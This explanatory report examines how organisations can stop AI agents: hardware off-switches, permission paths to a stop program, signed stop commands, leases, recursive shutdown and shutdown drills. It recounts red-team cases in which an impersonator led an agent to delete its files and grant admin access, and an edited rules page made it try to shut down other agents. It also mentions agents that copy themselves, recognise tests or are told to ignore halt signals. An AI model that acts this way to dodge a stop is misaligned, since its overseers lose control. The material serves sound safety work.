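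A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, which stops all the machines the customer rents from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI through hardware and rates this one usable today. A suspension doesn't stop machines the customer owns, and a customer who expects one can move to a provider in another country. Suspending the account may also stop the customer's own monitor if it runs on the same account.

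### Chips that need permission to run

All these methods require someone to reach the agent's machines, accounts or connections. That may be impossible if someone has stolen the chips it runs on or smuggled them abroad. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. Petrie proposes a chip that stops by default and runs only while it has permission.

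Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control some essential part of the chip, such as a piece of its addition logic. Each block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
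4. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add 400 million to the 80 billion already on a chip like Nvidia's H100, an increase of 0.5%.

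Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a lost connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. But chips would also keep running for days after the authoriser decides to stop them. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, a licence would last ten times as long on a chip doing a tenth of the expected work. Cutting the power is much faster where somebody can do it, and it resets the allowance to zero, so the chip would need a new licence to start again.

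Each licence covers a whole chip rather than a single agent, so withholding one stops everything the chip is doing. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work. The design is meant to counter an adversary trying to use 10,000 or more chips without permission, and it would be poorly suited to stopping a single agent that handles a wholesaler's invoices.

Hardware off-switches are also years away. Ansari finds that they still need research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of at least five and a half years. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that existing chips might receive within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software built into them, but people with physical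 access to the chips could attack this version more easily.

Another scheme that Ansari describes, from a RAND report, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. This would make the chip nearly useless for training a large model, but an agent whose model normally takes three seconds per step would still act every five minutes and could send more than a hundred wrong invoices overnight.

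*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping AI chips in a small number of large data centres and offering smaller buyers remote access instead. Providers could then stop more of the world's agents through ordinary account suspensions, without new hardware. Both this approach and disabling chips remotely would give a few organisations the power to stop a great deal of computing. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, because many states would refuse to give another country that power over them.

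### A permission graph with one bad path

Every method in the table except asking the model can satisfy controller override, but only if **the agent cannot alter the stop path through any sequence of permitted actions**. The stop path is everything the command relies on between the controller and the part that carries it out, including the controller's account, the connection and the stop program.

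The condition refers to sequences because permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose the wholesaler's server has these three:

| Who or what | Can | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | edit | Backup script |
| Backup script | act as | Administrator's account |
| Administrator's account | edit | Stop program |

The orchestrator has no permission to edit the stop program. But it can add a line to the backup script, which runs every night with the administrator's rights, and that line can edit the stop program:

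orchestrator → backup script → administrator's account → stop program

An agent might delete the stop program by accident, for example by adding a line of code that deletes old files to free disk space when the stop program is among them.

An administrator can find such paths with a simple search. It marks everything the agent can alter or use, then everything those things can alter or use, and so on until it finds nothing new. If the search marks any part of the stop path, the condition fails. A computer can search a graph with thousands of permissions almost instantly.

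Removing any one of the three permissions breaks the path. The wholesaler could make the backup script read-only, or run it under an account that can only copy files. It could also move the stop program to a separate machine where the server's administrator account has no rights. Moving the program is probably best, because it also breaks any unnoticed paths through that account.

A stop mechanism on the agents' own machines would have been very unreliable in the study by Shapira and colleagues, because the agents could edit every file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions, and some had full administrator rights. But each agent ran in its own virtual machine, so a stop command sent to the cloud service hosting that machine would not have depended on any of those files.

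### When the permissions can change

The search assumes that permissions stay the same, but agents create files, start sub-agents and may be able to grant permissions to others. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman examined this problem in their 1976 paper *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Fixed commands could check the table, change its entries and add rows and columns. They asked whether a given permission could ever appear where it hadn't been before.

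They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every such system. Their proof, like the one by Alfonseca and colleagues about harm, relies on the fact that no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish. The commands can simulate any program, and a designer can arrange for the permission to appear only if that program finishes.

A company may still be able to check its own server. The question can always be answered if each command makes only a single change. It can also be answered if the commands can't add rows or columns, although this can take impractically long in the worst case. It helps to choose rules that are easy to check. For instance, the wholesaler could forbid its agents to grant any permission they don't already have, and give each sub-agent no more than its parent's permissions. New sub-agents then can't reach anything that the first search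 didn't mark. The search also has to include folders whose contents other programs run, because an agent can put a new script in one.

People are harder to account for. If an agent can e-mail an administrator who acts on its requests, the agent has a path to everything the administrator can change, and a list of file permissions won't show that path.

### A stranger called Chris

If a stop command works for anybody who sends it, an attacker can use it too. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher tried to impersonate Ash's owner, Chris. After Ash refused the researcher's requests for private information, the researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was different from Chris's, and refused again.

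In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. It accepted the stranger as its owner and, when told to shut down, began preparing to do so. It also deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the stranger administrative access.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to do so. An agent trained to accept every request to stop would be even easier to attack in this way, so training agents to defer makes authentication more important.

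Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but this helps only on platforms that have such IDs, and it leaves the decision to the model. A stronger design has the stop program check a digital signature on the command and then end the process without consulting the agent. The signed command should include the time or a number that is valid only once. Otherwise, someone who copied a genuine command could reuse it later to stop the agents again.

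### One keyholder or two

Strict authentication can prevent a genuine stop, for example if the only person with the key is on a flight. Giving keys to more people solves that problem but creates more keys to steal. Suppose three people hold keys. When a stop is needed, each is available with probability 0.95. Over a year, each person's key has a 0.01 probability of falling into the wrong hands. If these events are independent, the results are:

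| Keys needed | Probability that a needed stop can be issued | Probability that a thief can issue one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.9999 | 0.030 |
| Two of three | 0.993 | 0.0003 |
| Three of three | 0.857 | 0.000001 |

If a stop requires one of three people, a needed stop fails only when all three are unavailable, which has probability 0.05³. If it requires two of three, the stop goes ahead when exactly two are available (3 × 0.95² × 0.05) or all three are (0.95³). Replacing 0.95 with 0.01 and 0.05 with 0.99 in these formulas gives the thief's chances.

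Requiring a second key makes a wrongful stop about a hundred times less likely, but a failure to stop 58 times more likely. Which matters more depends on how much harm each would do. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of needing to stop its agents during the year, and a thief who can issue a stop will do so. One-of-three is then better only if missing a needed stop is at least 41 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That could easily be true of agents that can leak a whole customer database. It is less likely for agents that run a hospital's appointment system, where an unnecessary stop does real harm. Perez notes that even an escalator's stop button can injure riders if someone presses it without cause.

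The second key also slows the decision. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, says someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". A company could let any one keyholder pause the agents and require two to restart them or delete their saved state. A thief with one key could then interrupt the agents' work but not destroy it.

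The weakest assumption here is that each key is stolen independently of the others. If all three people keep their keys in the same password manager, a thief who breaks into it gets all three. If the chance of a break-in is 0.01, the probability of a wrongful stop is also 0.01, however many keys the company requires.

With chip licences, the keyholders sign permission to run instead of an order to stop. If two of three signatures are necessary, two keyholders must object to stop the chips. If all three are necessary, any keyholder can stop the chips by refusing or just by being unavailable, and there is a 14% chance that somebody is unavailable at each attempt to renew. Petrie's licences would last long enough to try again. Petrie also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Ansari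 found no prototype of a related proposal, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start, and no agreed answer to what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. It was responding to several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation, and it intends to replace the advice with formal guidance, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.

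The NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately when they detect an incident or someone reports one. It says agents should run only inside a robust sandbox that controls what they can communicate with. Organisations should also make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent they are dealing with, so that they know whom to contact about a problem.

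According to DIGIT, the advice on instructions to the model is "do not rely on prompting alone". The NCSC recommends combining prompts with technical controls. Where the risks are higher, it also recommends naming the people responsible for each agent's activity and monitoring that activity in real time. In an NCSC statement about the same incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detection after the fact will not be enough.

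This advice is sensible and clearly favours enforcement over cooperation, but the word "immediately" makes it hard to meet. The wholesaler could name a responsible person, buy a product with a stop button and still have agents sending e-mails 55 minutes after someone pressed it. To check how quickly its agents stop, it could give a harmless test agent a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a fresh token, press the button, and record when the last activity ends.

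## Stopping a whole population of agents

A stop button that works on one agent may not stop hundreds. Some will miss the command, and if agents can start other agents, those still running may replace the ones that stopped. Researchers at Xerox encountered this problem more than forty years ago with much simpler programs.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network. At night, many of them were idle and ran a memory test. A worm was a program that ran on several of these machines at once, in copies called segments. Each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy, and the segments regularly reported to one another. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and assigned one segment to replace it. That segment queried machines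 one at a time until one reported that it was idle, then sent that machine a request to restart and load the worm over the network.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. They suspect that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that new segments crashed at once and the worm kept looking for more machines. They couldn't tell which machines were still running segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

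The worm had a built-in emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special packet into the network, telling every segment to stop whatever it was doing. The worm stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

The packet worked even though nobody had a list of the segments. The code that maintained the worm contained the instruction to obey the packet, so the worm's task didn't matter. It also helped that all the machines belonged to one research centre. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, meaning that one organisation can reach every agent. The segments also left nothing behind on the machines, because to protect users' files the researchers had left out the software needed to write to a local disk. Restarting a machine therefore removed its segment, but a modern agent's saved notes and scheduled jobs would have survived a restart.

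The main weakness of a stop packet is that it's a single message, so an agent that is offline when the controller sends it will miss it. Shoch and Hupp describe what happens to a two-segment worm when somebody disconnects the middle of the network cable. Each segment treats the other as dead and finds a new partner, so one worm becomes two. A stop packet sent from one end of the cable during the break would stop only the worm at that end, and the other could spread through the whole network again after the reconnection. The stop therefore has to stay in force so that agents receive it when they reconnect.

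### Passing the command down

An orchestrator usually knows which sub-agents it has started, so the controller can use it to pass on a stop command. This is called recursive shutdown, because each agent treats its own sub-agents the same way:

1. The controller tells the orchestrator to stop.
2. The orchestrator stops accepting work and launching sub-agents.
3. It passes the command to its sub-agents, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with any helpers of their own.
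4. An agent with no helpers brings its current action to a safe state, confirms to its parent and exits.
5. A parent confirms and exits only after all its sub-agents have confirmed.

Step 2 must come before step 3 because a sub-agent launched after the command went out would never receive it. Step 5 prevents orphans because a parent that exits immediately can't deal with a sub-agent that fails to respond.

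Time limits can undermine step 5. Suppose the operating system gives every program 10 seconds to close before killing it. The orchestrator's 10 seconds start first, so the system may kill it while it waits for a slow sub-agent. Agents lower in the tree need shorter limits, such as 6 seconds for the sub-agents and 3 for their helpers.

Recursive shutdown depends on each agent passing the command to its sub-agents. If a sub-agent with ten helpers has crashed, none of the ten will get the command. A controller with a good inventory of agents can avoid this by also contacting every agent directly. On a single machine, the operating system can keep a family of processes in one group and end them all with one instruction, including those whose parent process has already exited. If the family is spread over fifty machines, each machine needs its own instruction.

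### Knowing that delegated work has ended

The orchestrator may confirm a stop while work continues elsewhere. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop redirecting shipments. The operator sees the confirmation, but a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved an idealised version of this problem. One machine starts a computation, and the machines that receive work can delegate parts of it to others, any number of times. The machine that started the computation must detect when all the work has finished.

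Under their scheme, every message that delegates work must eventually get exactly one reply, which they call a signal. Each machine counts the messages it has sent that are still waiting for a signal. When an idle machine receives work, it records the sender as its parent. It can reply to later messages while still busy, but it must reply to its parent's first message last, and only when it has finished its own work and its count is zero.

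Suppose an orchestrator gives work to a sub-agent, which delegates part of it to a helper:

| Event | Orchestrator's count | Sub-agent's count |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator delegates to the sub-agent | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-agent delegates to the helper | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-agent finishes its own part | 1 | 1 |
| Helper finishes and signals to the sub-agent | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-agent signals to the orchestrator | 0 | 0 |

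In the third row the sub-agent has nothing left to do, but it can't signal yet because its helper is still working.

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting machine's count will reach zero within a finite number of steps after all the work has ended, and that if the count is zero, all the work has ended. The second result holds because a busy machine hasn't yet replied to its parent, so the parent's count is above zero and the parent can't reply to its own parent either. The same is true of each parent up to the starting machine, so its count is also above zero. The proof works for any network, including one where agents delegate to each other in circles.

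The scheme detects that work has ended but doesn't end it. It assumes that each participant sends a finite number of messages, but an agent running in a loop might never stop delegating. Recursive shutdown addresses this by forbidding new work, after which the counts can only fall.

Two other assumptions are harder to meet. The first is that every message and signal arrives and no participant crashes. If a sub-agent crashes before it replies, the orchestrator's count never reaches zero. This errs on the safe side, because the controller gets no false assurance that every agent has stopped, but somebody will have to investigate.

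The scheme also assumes that participants follow the rule and count all the work they hand over. Breaking this assumption is more dangerous because the count can reach zero while work remains. Suppose the wholesaler's orchestrator leaves the 02:00 ledger job with the server's scheduler without counting it. The count could then reach zero at 18:00, eight hours before the job runs. If the scheduler took part in the scheme, the count would stay above zero until the job finished or somebody cancelled it. Work passed through a shared file causes the same problem. The controller therefore needs an independent verifier as well as the counts.

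### Seven survivors out of 700

The numbers in this part are illustrations. Suppose a controller wants to stop 700 agents, roughly the number that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If each agent stops with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all of them stop is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

If each of 700 agents independently has a 99% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stop is less than one in a thousand, and on average seven keep running. For a 99% chance of stopping all 700, each agent could fail to stop only about once in 70,000 attempts.

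Failures are often not independent. If the only possible fault is in a stop program that all the agents share, then every agent stops 99% of the time, and none stops the other 1%. The average number left running is still seven. Repeating the command will probably stop agents that failed independently, but it won't help if the shared stop program is broken, so the controller needs a second method that doesn't rely on that program.

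Survivors matter much more if they can multiply. Seven agents that double in number every 10 minutes become 700 again in

10 × log₂(700/7) ≈ 66 minutes

People may take about an hour to respond. In July 2026, according to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That seems quick for an organisation that has to work out what is happening, but a population of agents that doubles every 10 minutes would grow 64-fold in an hour.

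The controller can search for survivors repeatedly. This is an old approach. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper copied itself around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and another called Reaper moved through the network looking for copies and logging them out. Suppose each sweep leaves 10% of the agents alive, and the survivors double every 10 minutes until the next one. The number falls only if

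0.1 × 2^(minutes between sweeps / 10) < 1

so the sweeps have to be less than about 33 minutes apart. Starting with 700 agents, an immediate first sweep leaves 70. What happens next depends on the interval:

| Minutes between sweeps | Change from one sweep to the next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Falls by 80% | Average below one after 30 minutes |
| 20 | Falls by 60% | Average below one after 100 minutes |
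| 30 | Falls by 20% | Average below one after 10 hours |
| 40 | Rises by 60% | Above 700 again after 200 minutes |

An average below one doesn't mean that every agent is gone, and even a single survivor can start the growth again.

If the controller first prevents agents from starting others, the average number of agents falls from 700 to 70, then 7, then 0.7, however long the sweeps take. Blocking new agents is therefore usually more urgent than ending existing ones. The calculation also assumes that the sweeps don't all miss the same agents, just as a capture-recapture estimate assumes about its scans.

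### Leases and death by default

The Xerox worm grew partly because a segment that stopped hearing from another treated it as dead and replaced it. The researchers later added a rule that a segment that kept having trouble receiving reports would treat itself as the cause and shut down.

Cells in the body follow a similar rule. They have a built-in program for destroying themselves, and constant "stay alive" signals keep it from running (*Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, 2004). Biologists call this process apoptosis, or "death by default". Sterritt and Hinchey (2005), in *From Here to Autonomicity*, look to such biological mechanisms for ways to build self-managing agents, and the work that borrows from apoptosis is called apoptotic computing. In its weaker form, the controller sends an agent a signal to destroy itself. In the stronger form, the agent stops unless it keeps receiving permission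 to continue, so a lost message stops the agent instead of leaving it running.

A lease implements the stronger form. Suppose each agent has a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. To stop the agents, the controller rejects further renewals, and every lease expires within 60 seconds. An agent whose clock runs 1% slow will stop up to about 0.6 seconds late. The controller doesn't need a record of where the agents are, and agents that are offline stop too.

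The drawback is that agents will also stop if the controller fails. Each agent has between 40 and 60 seconds left on its lease when an outage begins, so all of them will keep running through a 30-second outage but stop during a five-minute one. An attacker who can block renewals can also stop them. With a one-hour lease, agents would keep running through most outages, but a deliberate stop could take an hour, the same trade-off as with Petrie's chip licences. The wholesaler could use several renewal servers so that agents can still renew if one fails. But a stop order would then have to reach every server, because an agent refused by one could renew with another.

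Lease times can also add up. Suppose the controller renews the orchestrator's lease, the orchestrator renews its sub-agents' leases, and the sub-agents renew their helpers'. The orchestrator could renew a sub-agent's lease just before its own expires, and the sub-agent could do the same for a helper. With 60-second leases, the helper might then run for 180 seconds after the controller's decision. This can't happen if no lease may end later than the lease of the agent that granted it.

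An agent shouldn't be responsible for enforcing its own lease. A faulty agent program might keep running after the lease expires. Even a correct one could be paused just after checking its lease, resume an hour later and send one more payment. It's safer if the operating system ends the process and the services the agent uses reject any request without a current lease.

Tech Briefs describes a milder design, in which an agent enters a self-sleep state and can resume once the concern is resolved. This suits controller outages but, like a category 2 stop, is a poor choice for a dangerous agent.

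The controller may also need to stop agents when it can no longer monitor them. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these call for shutdown policies that cover monitor failure and tampering. A controller could implement this by renewing leases only while it receives regular reports from the monitor.

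### Limits on lifespan and numbers

Giving each agent a maximum lifespan may not reduce the population. One Xerox worm had a timer that ended each segment after a random interval, but the remaining segments replaced every segment that ended, as usual. The researchers used the timer so that they could test the replacement mechanism much more often.

A lifespan limit works better if each new agent inherits the deadline of the agent that launched it. Suppose the wholesaler's orchestrator starts at 09:00 and must stop by 17:00. A sub-agent launched at 16:50 then gets ten minutes, and so does any replacement it launches immediately. If each new agent received a fresh eight hours instead, the family could continue indefinitely. But inherited limits don't suit work with no natural end, such as watching a network, because somebody would have to approve a new family of agents periodically.

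Even with a limit on how many sub-agents each agent can start, the population can grow quickly. An orchestrator with twelve sub-agents makes 13 agents. If each sub-agent starts twelve helpers, the total is 157, and one more level brings it to 1,885. A shared budget limits the total much more tightly. For example, the orchestrator might have permission for 20 agents in total and have to give up part of that allowance whenever it lets a sub-agent start helpers. There would then never be more than 20 agents, however they divided the allowance.

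Something outside a population of agents should count them. The segments of the Xerox worm counted one another, so when communication failed they counted wrongly and the worm grew. Shoch and Hupp report that this could happen even if messages still got through in one direction, because one segment would detect no problem while another searched for a replacement. They therefore wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network. If a worm grew beyond certain limits, the watcher could restrict its size or shut it down. It also kept a log, which was invaluable for working out what had gone wrong.

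A cloud account can do much the same by limiting how many machines it will start. The limit covers only agents on that account, and one machine may run dozens of them. Still, if the agents can't move elsewhere, it gives the controller a rough upper bound on how many a sweep might have to find. After the early trouble, the worms ran reliably until the researchers deliberately stopped them, one after more than a month.

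### Jobs that start when agents stop

Large systems commonly have a larger version of the wholesaler's restart job. Cluster managers, the programs that run software across many machines, often keep a set number of copies of a program running. If an operator ends ten agents, the manager will start ten more, just as the worm replaced missing segments. The operator should first set the target number to zero, and the manager will then shut the agents down itself.

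Lu gives a related example, in which a program starts a job if it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Many of these jobs are useful, such as one that alerts an engineer or starts a backup system when an agent fails. But if the 60-second leases of 700 agents expire at once, that could set off 700 jobs within a minute. The controller has to disable the harmful ones before the agents stop. A job that starts agents could also need its own lease, and would then lose its permission when the agents lose theirs.

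In Lu's design, a coordinated shutdown also covers the agents that support a test, such as those that prepare tasks or review results. An operator may overlook these agents because they seem like part of the safety equipment. Saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings also need attention if they could restart the work.

The independent verifier starts its checks after the shutdown, because an urgent stop shouldn't wait for them. It records what it checked, what evidence it found and which questions remain open.

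The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices published in October as automatically shutting down the runs that caused the alarm and pausing similar agents. The organisation should then investigate whether the similar agents were involved or had the same fault, and look for persistence routes, such as hidden code that could reopen access later. Pausing similar agents makes sense because agents that share a model and a program are likely to share faults, but one false alarm could pause all of an organisation's agents.

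Restarting needs similar care. Before agents run again, the practices call for rebuilding them from versions known to be good and confirming that the shutdown mechanisms work. They also suggest replaying the steps that led to the incident, to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Restarting many agents at once can also cause trouble. When 120 Altos tried to restart from the network at the same time after a test, the server that supplied their software couldn't handle all the requests immediately. The researchers solved this by making each machine wait for a roughly random time. Without a similar delay, 700 agents requesting new leases in the same second might overload the controller just as it recovered from an outage.

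### Shutdown drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill before agents get access to any system. The organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access systems and aren't doing anything. The article says the drill must be run while the agents are working as a team, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what several do together.

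Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency, can reveal confusion about who decides, but not that a restart job has survived the stop. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and found that they needed to know who was behind it. NIST may use tabletop exercises to find gaps in its guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

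A drill should therefore include the parts most likely to survive a shutdown. The wholesaler could start with the earlier test, which used a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a fresh token. It could then add a helper for the sub-agent and a job that starts when a signal disappears. One test agent should ignore the polite request to stop, and another should be offline when the command goes out. After pressing the button, the employee reconnects the offline agent and keeps watching until the scheduled job's start time has passed.

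Eurasia Review also recommends that defence programmes show that their operators can continue essential work without the AI. An organisation that has never tried this may hesitate to shut the AI down in a real emergency, even if the shutdown mechanism works perfectly.

Successful drills provide less assurance than people might expect. If a shutdown fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successful drills in a row is

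0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, 300 drills without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 drills without a failure. An organisation that held one drill a day would need ten months to complete 300 and more than eight years to complete 3,000. It would probably change its agents many times before it finished, and Lu says that changes to the relevant configuration require new checks. Automated drills on test copies of the agents are much faster, but the copies may lack the messy connections that cause real failures.

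The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 drills took place on quiet weekday mornings with every monitor working, they would reveal little about a busy night when a monitor has failed. If the organisation divides the drills equally among ten conditions, it has only 30 for each, and 30 successes show only that the failure rate under that condition is below about 10%. The organisation may do better to concentrate on the worst plausible conditions, because a stop that works when the network is failing and the agents are busy will probably also work on a quiet morning.

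Lu warns that a capable agent may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, so a drill that only asks agents to stop could make shutdown look more reliable than it is. Forced stops are less affected because the operating system ends a process in the same way whether or not the model recognised the drill. An agent that expected a real stop might still copy itself elsewhere first, so the drill should also test whether agents can copy themselves.

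## Stopping agents that someone else runs

An organisation can rehearse stopping its own agents, but not another organisation's. When the wholesaler's agents demand ten times what a customer owes, the customer can't end the orchestrator's process or revoke its keys, and probably doesn't know that there are twelve sub-agents. The customer can refuse to pay, block the e-mails and ask somebody else, such as the wholesaler, its cloud company or a court, to stop the agents, but any of them may decline even if they are able to do it.

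### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on rules. Open environments have no central authority.

The table applies this report's three assumptions to those tiers.

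| Tier | Who can find an agent | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation, from its own inventory and logs | The organisation, except for a model it rents | The organisation |
| Federated | The member that runs it; the marketplace sees only its account and transactions | The member that runs it | That member; the marketplace can only shut it out |
| Open | Its operator; the party it harms may see only the effects | Its operator | Its operator, or a firm the operator depends on; others can only keep it out of their own systems |

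Adding one outside agent can move a system into another tier. If the wholesaler lets customers' own agents reply to its invoices, and no shared rules bind all the agents, the wholesaler still governs its sub-agents but no longer the whole exchange.

In the federated tier, members can agree in advance on how to stop agents. A marketplace could admit only agents whose owners name a contact, pass a shutdown drill and accept a lease that the marketplace renews. Ending the lease would remove an agent from the marketplace, but the agent could keep running elsewhere.

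Agreements without penalties are weaker. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, and antivirus companies, internet providers and domain name registries had to work together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

In open environments, a website can refuse an agent's requests if it can recognise them, and agent identifiers would make recognition easier. The website's owner may also have to go to court. Perez recounts that eBay failed to block another company's crawler (a program that collects web pages) by technical means, and won a court order against it in 2000. When LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from copying its users' profiles, hiQ obtained an order against the block. LinkedIn prevailed in 2022, more than five years after the dispute began. Neither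 case involved a modern agent, but Perez expects disputes about blocking agents to start from such precedents.

### Telling a visiting agent to halt

A website has no access to the program that runs a visitor's agent, but the agent reads the website's pages. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a signal on a page can make a malicious agent halt. Their benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 harmful requests, disguised in ten known ways so that models would be less likely to refuse them. The requests cover eight kinds of harm, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data, and the agents carried them out on seven test websites.

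The researchers used four kinds of agent. One read only text, one could also see the page, and one had standing instructions to ignore signals to halt. These three ran on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. The fourth ran on a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed.

Some models refuse a harmful request before they reach the signal, so the signal did not cause the refusal. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude those runs and report the share of the remaining runs in which the agent halted as soon as it met the signal, before doing any harm. If agents refuse on their own in 20 of 100 runs and halt at the signal in 40, the halt rate is 40/80, or 50%.

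They compared four signals. The halt rates below are averages over all thirteen combinations of model and agent. The last column gives the results of a separate test on 250 harmless tasks, which used only GPT-5.2.

| Signal | Malicious agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, the researchers' own method | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten signal | 46.3% | 0.8% |
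| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised text | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Halt rates varied widely between models. AutoGuard halted 98% of the Grok-4.3 agents that could see the page. Averaged over all four signals, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4. The legal notice halted 73% of the text-only GPT-5.2 agents. It halted almost none of the agents without safety training, but AutoGuard halted 39% of them.

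AutoGuard's average fell from 56.8% for ordinary text-only agents to 16.4% for agents instructed to ignore such signals, and the handwritten signal's fell from 62.9% to 7.7%. This is a serious weakness because anyone who deploys an agent to do harm can add the same instructions. The signal does not provide controller override, because it relies on the agent obeying the website against its operator's wishes. It is more likely to stop an agent whose operator was careless than one whose operator expected resistance.

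Even 16.4% is probably optimistic for a real website. Lee and colleagues put the signal on the second page of every run, so every agent that hadn't already refused encountered it. A real agent may never visit the page with the signal, or its program may remove the signal before the model reads it. The researchers also ran each combination only once and measured whether agents halted, not how much harm the agents did.

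The effect on harmless agents may worry a website's owner more. Suppose 1,000 agents visit an online shop and 10 are malicious. At the rates for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would halt about 5 of the malicious agents, and the other 990 agents would complete about 218 tasks instead of 779. The shop would lose roughly 112 legitimate tasks for every malicious agent halted.

Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only where an agent could do the most damage, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. A shop can also refuse a suspicious payment or download, which works whether or not the agent cooperates.

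Developers have good reason to make agents less responsive to these signals. Nothing in a signal proves who wrote it, so a vandal might put one in a product review to halt other shoppers' agents. Developers already try to stop agents from obeying instructions planted in web pages, and if they succeed, agents will probably also respond less to the website's own signals. Lee and colleagues regard the signals as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for stating limits that agents must respect.

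### Who stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

If the website can't stop the agent and the agent's operator won't, someone else needs the authority to order a stop. Perez studied how often anyone stops harmful AI systems, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

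In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
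| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

Perez examined 972 cases in which nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, which he attributes in 506 cases to a lack of legal authority rather than technology.

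For autonomous systems the balance was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The study is therefore much better evidence about AI in general than about software agents, and it does not show that software agents mostly need better off-switches.

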